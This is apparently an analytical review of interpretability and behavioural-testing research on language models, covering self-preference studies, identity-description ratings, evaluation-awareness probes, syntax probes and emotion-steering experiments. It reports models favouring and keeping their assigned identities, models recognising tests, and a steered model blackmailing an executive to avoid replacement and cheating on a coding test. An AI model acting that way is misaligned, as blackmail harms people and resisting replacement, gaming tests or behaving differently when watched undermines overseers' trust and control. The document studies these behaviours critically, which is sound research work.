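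The preference therefore mostly follows the name in the prompt. The remaining effect could mean that Gemini has some information about which model it is, or that its training data made it more favourable to the word "Gemini". The effects also appeared when the other name was Kingo, an invented model, so they don't depend on what the models had learned about a particular competitor.

The models also favoured the company that makes whichever model they had been told they were. Their attitudes to the companies' chief executives were harder to change, shifting significantly in three of four comparisons. Lehr and colleagues also found self-preference in evaluations of job candidates, security software proposals and medical chatbots, where bias would do more harm than in a word game.

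They call the cause "self-recognition", but the preference may have a simpler explanation. A system prompt that says "You are Gemini" also mentions Gemini just before the task, and a model might link a recently mentioned name with positive words. A control could mention the name just as prominently without giving it to the model, for example by saying that the user works on Gemini. The mention would be enough to explain any preference that remained. If the preference disappeared, the words "You are" would matter, but the model might still only be playing the role that the prompt describes.

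### Rating a change of identity

In 2026, researchers used longer descriptions to study which accounts of themselves models accept. They put one of seven descriptions in the system prompt and told the model they might replace that description. The model gave its reasons, then rated a switch to each of the seven from strongly negative (−2) to strongly positive (+2). The descriptions had neutral labels and appeared in random order. The researchers tested fifteen models from six companies, with ten trials for each combination of model and starting description. The averages below exclude the model's ratings of the description it already had.

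| Description offered | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The model is its weights (the numbers it learned in training) | +0.59 |
| The same description in different words | +0.58 |
| The model is its character | +0.58 |
| The model has a professional role, with little about what it is | −0.02 |
| The model is a member of a research project | −0.81 |
| The model has a list of rules to follow | −0.96 |
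| The model is its weights, with contradictions added | −1.72 |

This design tests both invariance and sensitivity. Completely rewriting the first description barely changed its rating, with a gap of no more than 0.12 in 14 of the 15 models. Adding contradictions lowered the rating by 2.3 points. The professional description, a neutral control of about the same length, was rated near zero, which shows that the models didn't simply like any long, well-written text.

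Other comparisons are harder to interpret. The list of rules referred to tools that didn't exist, so models may have rated it poorly because of the false references rather than the rules. The rankings also differed between models. GPT-5.2 rated the professional description highest (+1.15) and gave the rules a positive rating (+0.55), which may reflect how OpenAI trains its models.

The contradictory description also appeared in the same list as the version without contradictions, which would have made the flaws easy to spot. Another researcher avoided this in a follow-up with five models. The follow-up used a coherent and a contradictory version of six self-descriptions, and no model saw both versions of the same description together. The coherent version still had the higher average in every case.

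But when the contradictory description was already in the system prompt, the models gave it the highest average rating of all the options in 36 of 48 cases. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 accounted for most of these. Grok 4.3 criticised contradictions in the other descriptions while calling its own consistent. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions in its own description but sometimes explained them away. As in Lehr and colleagues' experiments, the models tended to favour whatever identity the prompt had given them, and here they sometimes did so despite a flaw they could detect elsewhere.

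The original researchers found the same tendency with coherent descriptions. In a second experiment with 13 models, those given one of six detailed identities chose to keep it 75% to 96% of the time. Models given only a one-line description, with their name and the fact that they were an AI assistant, preferred to switch 84% of the time. The one-line description differs from the others in length as well as content, so this comparison needs a length-matched control like the one in the first experiment.

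Ratings like these can show which differences between descriptions a model responds to and whether it responds the same way after rewording, but not that it wants to keep an identity or has one apart from the prompt. Companies train models to talk about themselves in particular ways, often expressing a good deal of uncertainty, and a model may just give high ratings to descriptions that match this training. Some models also wrote that the contradictions looked like a deliberate test, which may have affected their answers.

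A model gives up nothing by rating a description highly, and Slater and colleagues' results on false beliefs show how much answers and actions can differ. Researchers could instead give an agent a task and let it edit its own system prompt, which would include a description that makes the task slightly harder. If the agent kept a highly rated description despite the added difficulty, but dropped a neutral one of the same length, the ratings would have predicted something about its behaviour.

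## What the results say about what a model represents

Suppose a model correctly judges whether each of several hundred short programs sorts a list in ascending order. Many of the programs have misleading names, a baseline that uses only surface features does no better than guessing, and the researchers have run every program to check the answers. They might say that the model "represents" what a program does. They could mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

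| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers depend on what the program does, over the range tested | Controlled edits that show both sensitivity and invariance | How the model gets its answers, and how it would do outside that range |
| The model has an internal state that carries what the program does | A probe that still works when names, layout and the expected answer vary independently of what the program does | Whether the model uses the state |
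| The model uses that state to answer | Changing the state, with the input fixed, changes the answer as predicted, and random changes of the same size do not | Whether the model also has other ways to get the answer |

Behavioural tests like those for sorting programs are evidence for the claim in the top row. The model's answers come from its activations, so if it answers differently for ascending and descending programs, its activations must differ too. But that difference may only reflect the "yes" or "no" the model is about to give. To check, researchers can ask half the time whether the program *fails* to sort in ascending order, which reverses the correct answer without changing the program. A probe that reads what the program does should be unaffected, while one that reads the coming answer will get those items backwards.

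To show that the model uses the state, researchers have to intervene on its activations. They could take the activations for an ascending program, replace the part that the probe reads with the same part from a descending program, and see whether the answer changes to "no". They also need to check that the model can still answer other questions about the program, because a large enough disturbance will disrupt any answer.

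### Whether behaviour is enough

Lovering and Pavlick, who tested neural networks on invented words for pictures of shapes, argue that having a concept is a matter of what a system does and why. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the system stores its concepts as symbols or as lists of numbers. They turned the idea into four tests and ran them on five networks:

- **The word should follow the picture.** When the shape, layout or edge changes, the predicted word should change to match. The networks were right about 98% of the time on ordinary pictures. When colour had predicted the word in 99% of the training pictures, the pretrained networks still got about 75% right on pictures where colour no longer helped.
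- **A concept should be the same in every combination.** A probe that learns to detect "vertical" from pictures of ovals should also work on rectangles. Accuracy on new combinations was around 75% after training on a single example word for each concept, and higher after training on more words.
- **Concepts should be separable.** Removing the information about layout from the activations should leave the information about shape and edge. This mostly worked.
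- **Concepts should affect the answer.** Once the information about layout is gone, the system should no longer be able to distinguish words that differ only in layout. All five networks failed this test, as they still distinguished such words far more often than chance would allow.

Only the test of whether the word follows the picture is purely behavioural. Even researchers who define concepts by what a system does therefore found they had to examine its internal workings to learn why it behaves as it does.

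The failures have two possible explanations. The networks may have chosen the word using information that the layout probe had not detected, perhaps a separate representation of the whole combination. Or the removal method may have been too weak, since it deleted only the most prominent direction in the activations. Deleting more directions damaged every concept, including the ones that Lovering and Pavlick wanted to keep. They accept that they can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

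The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no amount of correct behaviour is enough to make a system intelligent. He imagines a machine that can hold an hour-long typed conversation. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with it and types that conversation's second sentence. After the person's next remark, it picks a conversation that begins with all three sentences, and so on. Its replies are always sensible, but Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

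Block claims only that some ways of producing the right behaviour don't count as intelligence. He compares the machine to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but is just passing each one's moves to the other. Block doesn't think an intelligent being must process information as people do, and Martians with very different minds could be just as intelligent.

Block argues that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. It therefore doesn't matter to his argument that nobody could build it, and he himself puts the number of conversations at about 10¹⁵⁰⁰, more than the number of particles in the universe. He says that changing the definition to rule out systems that rely on an exponentially growing search would concede his point, because that is a condition on internal processing. *Behaviorism and psychologism*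 argues instead that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If that is right, the example doesn't show that internal processes matter.

*In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) sums up Block's objection as the worry that a machine has only memorised its answers. Researchers can often rule this out for a real model because its size limits how much it can store. Suppose they ask a model whether the sum of ten whole numbers from 0 to 99 is even. There are 10²⁰ lists of ten such numbers, so a table with a one-bit answer for each would need 10²⁰ bits. A model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters can store only about 10¹¹ bits. If it had memorised as many answers as it could and guessed the rest, its chance of getting 30 random lists right would be about one in a billion.

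A model that hasn't memorised the answers could get every list right by adding up the numbers or by counting how many of them are odd, since the sum is even exactly when that count is even. The two methods give the same answer for every list, so distinguishing them requires a different question, such as whether the sum is above 500, which a model can't determine just by counting odd numbers.

This example supports Block's point that correct answers to one kind of question don't reveal the mechanism. It also supports his opponents' reply that a difference in mechanism usually shows up in some other behaviour, if researchers think to test it. If two systems would behave identically in every possible situation, it makes no practical difference which one someone uses. Researchers need to know the mechanism mainly when they can't test the situations they care about, such as rare or dangerous ones.

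### Why failing a test is ambiguous

A model may also carry information about a property without using it on the test. Suppose a company instructs its AI agent always to use a certain tool, and the agent keeps using it after the tool breaks. The agent's choices don't depend on whether the tool works, but it may have detected from the error messages that the tool is broken, in which case it could report the fault if asked.

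Block makes a similar point about intelligence. A machine that can act intelligently might not do so because its programmers have made it believe that this is against its interests. He therefore distinguishes a capacity from a disposition to use it, much as psychologists distinguish competence from performance.

When a model fails a test, researchers can ask the question another way or train a probe to look for the missing information. But the probe's answers can also rely on surface features, just as the model's can.

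### Probes for "evaluation awareness"

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves more safely when it recognises a test, safety tests will make it look safer than it is. To find out whether models have this ability, researchers have trained probes to distinguish a model's activations on benchmark questions from its activations on ordinary users' messages. The probes do very well, but benchmark questions usually have a fixed layout, such as a question with four lettered options, and users' messages don't.

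In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) used prompts with every combination of format (benchmark-style or casual) and purpose (evaluation or deployment). The benchmark-style evaluation prompts came from three public tests, MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. The casual deployment prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. An AI model rewrote some of these messages as benchmark questions to make the benchmark-style deployment prompts. The casual evaluation prompts were the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.

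Devbunova trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The standard probe learned only from benchmark-style evaluation prompts and casual deployment prompts, as in earlier work, while the retrained probe learned from all four sets. The table shows how often each probe labelled a prompt as evaluation.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark style | 98.8% | 98.5% |
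| Evaluation, casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark style | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| **Format effect** (points) | 97 | 3 |
| **Context effect** (points) | 2 | 96 |

Each effect is an average, as in other crossed designs. For the standard probe, the format effect is the average of 98.8 points for evaluation prompts and 94.5 for deployment prompts, and the context effect is the average of 4.3 points in benchmark style and 0 in casual style. This probe would have looked almost perfect in a test that used only the two kinds of prompt it was trained on.

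Further checks suggest that the probe responds to layout. Before training the standard probe, Devbunova matched the lengths of the two sets, because the benchmark questions had originally been about twice as long. The probe labelled about 0% of users' messages as evaluation when they were rewritten in a formal academic tone with the same layout. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites accidentally included an answer, and removing these answers raised the share labelled as evaluation from 55–70% to 94–95%. The results were similar in all the layers Devbunova examined.

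This is good evidence that the standard probe detects benchmark format. Devbunova also concludes that the retrained probe learned the underlying concept of evaluation, but the evidence for this is much weaker. All the casual evaluation prompts, and no others, came from MuTual. They were also shorter than the rest. The retrained probe could have learned to recognise lines from MuTual, and separately to distinguish real benchmark questions from an AI model's imitations. Testing it on held-back prompts from the same four sets wouldn't reveal this.

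A better check is to test the probes on prompts from a new source, which Devbunova does in an appendix. Neither probe labelled any of the 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation. These prompts come from publicly available safety tests, so if that makes them evaluation prompts, the retrained probe was wrong about all of them. Devbunova warns against using such probes as general safety monitors because of this result, but it is also evidence that the probe had not learned a general concept of evaluation.

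The right answers are also unclear. The labels record where a text came from, which a reader often couldn't work out. The first line of a MuTual dialogue no longer tests anything without the rest of the dialogue and the question about it. A user's message rewritten as a question with four options looks like a test. The standard probe's 94.5% may therefore be reasonable given the evidence in the prompt. Having people label the same four sets would show how much of the measured error comes from the original labels.

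### A wider test on open models

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models using Devbunova's prompts and several other tests. They measured performance as the chance that a random evaluation prompt gets a higher score than a random deployment prompt, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On conversation transcripts, 24 of the 37 models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

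On the crossed prompts, the best score was 0.622. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 on the transcripts to 0.508, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both tended to call anything in benchmark style an evaluation. Some models scored well below 0.5, including one at 0.329. With 5,733 prompts, chance can't explain a score that low, so that model was probably responding to some cue associated with the wrong answer. The doubts about the answer key apply here too.

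Nayan and colleagues argue that the models represent the difference between test-like and deployment-like questions better than their answers suggest. They asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to tell the two kinds apart, then added different instructions to the same questions. They also trained a probe on the original versions only.

| Version | Model's accuracy | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.5% | 0.996 |
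| Asks for a fixed answer format and says the reasoning will be assessed | 51.0% | 0.983 |
| Says that the assistant is an AI undergoing testing | 42.7% | 0.991 |
| Also describes how training would modify the AI | 33.8% | 0.991 |

They conclude that the added text makes the model answer incorrectly without destroying its internal representation. If so, this is a clear case of a model failing a test despite having the information it needed.

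These results can be read in other ways. The last two versions include a statement that the model is being tested, so "test" may be a reasonable answer even when the original question looks like deployment. The model's answers also still depended on the kind of question, but in reverse. There were equal numbers of each kind, so accuracy of 33.8% means that the model answered "test" about 32 percentage points more often for the deployment-like questions than for the test-like ones. With the original wording, it answered "test" 15 points more often for the test-like questions.

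The probe's score is also hard to interpret. The new instructions come before or after the original question, whose wording stays the same, so a probe that relied on surface features of the questions could keep working. On the crossed prompts, the probes for ten Gemma models scored between 0.63 and 0.75 at each model's best layer, but between 0.46 and 0.60 when averaged over all layers. Choosing the best of 25 or more layers after seeing the results inflates the score, so researchers should choose the layer on one set of prompts and test it on another.

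Nayan and colleagues also intervened on the supposed representation. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations for evaluation and deployment prompts, then added this difference to the model's activations as it ran, a technique called *steering*. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers at once lowered its score on the transcripts by 0.12, while a random change of the same size lowered it by about 0.01. Steering also changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. In three other models, steering a single layer had almost no effect.

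The random control makes this good evidence that the model uses whatever this direction represents, but that may not be awareness of being tested. Steering towards "evaluation" made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, whereas average compliance fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the researchers told 35 models that a grader would assess their answers. The direction may represent benchmark format, or a sense that the situation isn't real. Researchers could test this by calculating separate directions for format and context from the crossed prompts and steering with each.

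### Syntax probes and grammatical behaviour

If a probe finds the information that a model relies on, models with better probe results should generally behave better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this for grammar in 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to identify from the activations which words in a sentence are grammatically linked, then compared each model's probe accuracy with its score on BLiMP, a benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

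None of the three probes significantly predicted the models' overall BLiMP scores (p = 0.12, 0.16 and 0.998). When Agarwal and colleagues looked at 13 areas of grammar separately, two of the probes significantly predicted scores on matching words such as "himself" to the right noun, and no other result was significant. They treat even this result with caution because a control probe, trained to recover how similar in meaning two words are, significantly predicted the models' scores on irregular word forms. Recovering similarity in meaning shouldn't require any syntax, so a correlation with one area of grammar doesn't show that a probe has found the relevant syntax.

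They also compared the probe's and the model's results on individual sentences. In "The guests who conceal every waiter donate", the verb has to agree with "guests", not the nearer noun "waiter". If the model uses the link between "guests" and "donate" to reject "donates", it should tend to succeed on the sentences where the probe finds that link. For most models, in three of the four difficult sets of sentences, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40–60% of sentences. The figure would be similar if their successes were unrelated. For example, if the probe is right on 70% of sentences and the model on 60%, their results will match by chance on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%.

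Comparing whole models gives weaker evidence than comparing sentences. The published results for the best-known of the three probes imply a correlation of about 0.28 with the overall BLiMP score. With 32 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship is quite possible. Most of the models also had similar BLiMP scores, which left little variation to predict.

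The results show that a syntax probe's accuracy can't replace behavioural tests. Nayan and colleagues found no better relationship for evaluation awareness. How well a probe could distinguish tests from real use had a correlation of −0.11 with how well the model itself detected tests. Agarwal and colleagues propose making tests like BLiMP the gold standard for grammatical competence. That seems reasonable for deciding which model handles grammar better, but the 5-gram baseline, which doesn't represent sentence structure, also got some BLiMP items right.

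### Emotion concepts and a rising dose

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used test texts with nearly identical wording but very different meanings to study how Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, represents emotions. They stress that their results don't imply that the model feels anything.

The researchers asked the model to write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, covering 100 topics. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This gave a direction in the activations for each emotion, such as "afraid" or "calm". The strength of the "afraid" signal in a new text is how far the activations point in the "afraid" direction. Features unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the signals, so they also removed the main directions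 in which activations varied across emotionally neutral texts.

A signal calculated from frightening stories might respond only to frightening words. To test this, the researchers used a message in which a user says they have just taken a certain amount of Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain, and changed only the number of milligrams. They measured the signals immediately before the model's reply. According to Anthropic's summary, the "afraid" signal rose and the "calm" signal fell as the dose became life-threatening.

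Frightening words can't explain why the signal rises with the dose, since the message contains none. But a signal that rose with any larger number would give the same result. To tell whether the signal tracks danger or only the size of the number, researchers could test a quantity that becomes more dangerous as it falls, such as the minutes of air a diver has left. They could also check the shape of the curve. The usual adult limit for paracetamol is 4,000 mg a day, so a signal that tracks danger should change little between 200 and 800 mg and rise steeply at several thousand.

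In two versions of a related message, a user says they feel great after taking 1,000 or 8,000 mg and asks for help getting more. At the digit that differs, the model's early layers show no clear difference in the "terrified" signal. The difference appears in later layers and is largest just before the reply. This suggests that the model combines the number with the rest of the message, because a simple reaction to the digit would probably appear early.

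Another of the team's probes shows why this kind of check is necessary. It was meant to test whether the model keeps track of a character's emotion throughout a conversation, including when the character hides it. On held-back dialogues, the probe chose the right emotion from 15 options 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of scenario, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. Devbunova's retrained probe may have the same fault.

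To test whether the emotion signals affect behaviour, the researchers steered the model by adding or subtracting a signal at 5% of the typical strength of its activations. In one scenario, the model works as a company's email assistant and discovers that it will soon be replaced, and that the executive responsible is having an affair. In another, it has to write code that passes a speed test no honest solution can pass, but it can cheat by exploiting a pattern in the test data. The table shows how often the steered model blackmailed the executive or cheated on the test.

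| Change to the signals | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Adding each signal has the opposite effect to subtracting it, which would be unlikely if steering merely disrupted the model. Adding "happy" or "sad" instead reduced blackmail, so the increase isn't a general effect of steering or of negative emotions. A lower rate of blackmail doesn't always mean better behaviour. With a lot of added "angry", the rate fell because the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

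The blackmail results come from an early version of the model. The final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it never blackmailed anyone. Evaluation awareness can therefore hide an effect that researchers are looking for, regardless of how well probes detect that awareness.

The dose test and these interventions mostly concern different signals. The "afraid" signal rose with the dose, but steering with it made the model harsher towards users and had mixed effects on how readily it gave in to them. The "calm" signal connects the two kinds of evidence better, since it fell as the dose rose and also affected blackmail and cheating. But those situations have little in common with an overdose. To show that the model uses the "afraid" signal when responding to an overdose, researchers could keep the dose at 8,000 mg, reduce the signal and see whether the warning became less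 urgent. They should also ask the steered model what a safe dose is, in case the steering has damaged its knowledge of the drug.

The model's replies wouldn't always reveal such an influence. In the coding task, the model cheated every time when its "desperate" representation was stronger, but the example transcript Sofroniew and colleagues describe has no visible sign of desperation. When its "calm" representation was weaker, the model also cheated every time, but it wrote in capital letters and asked whether it was supposed to cheat.
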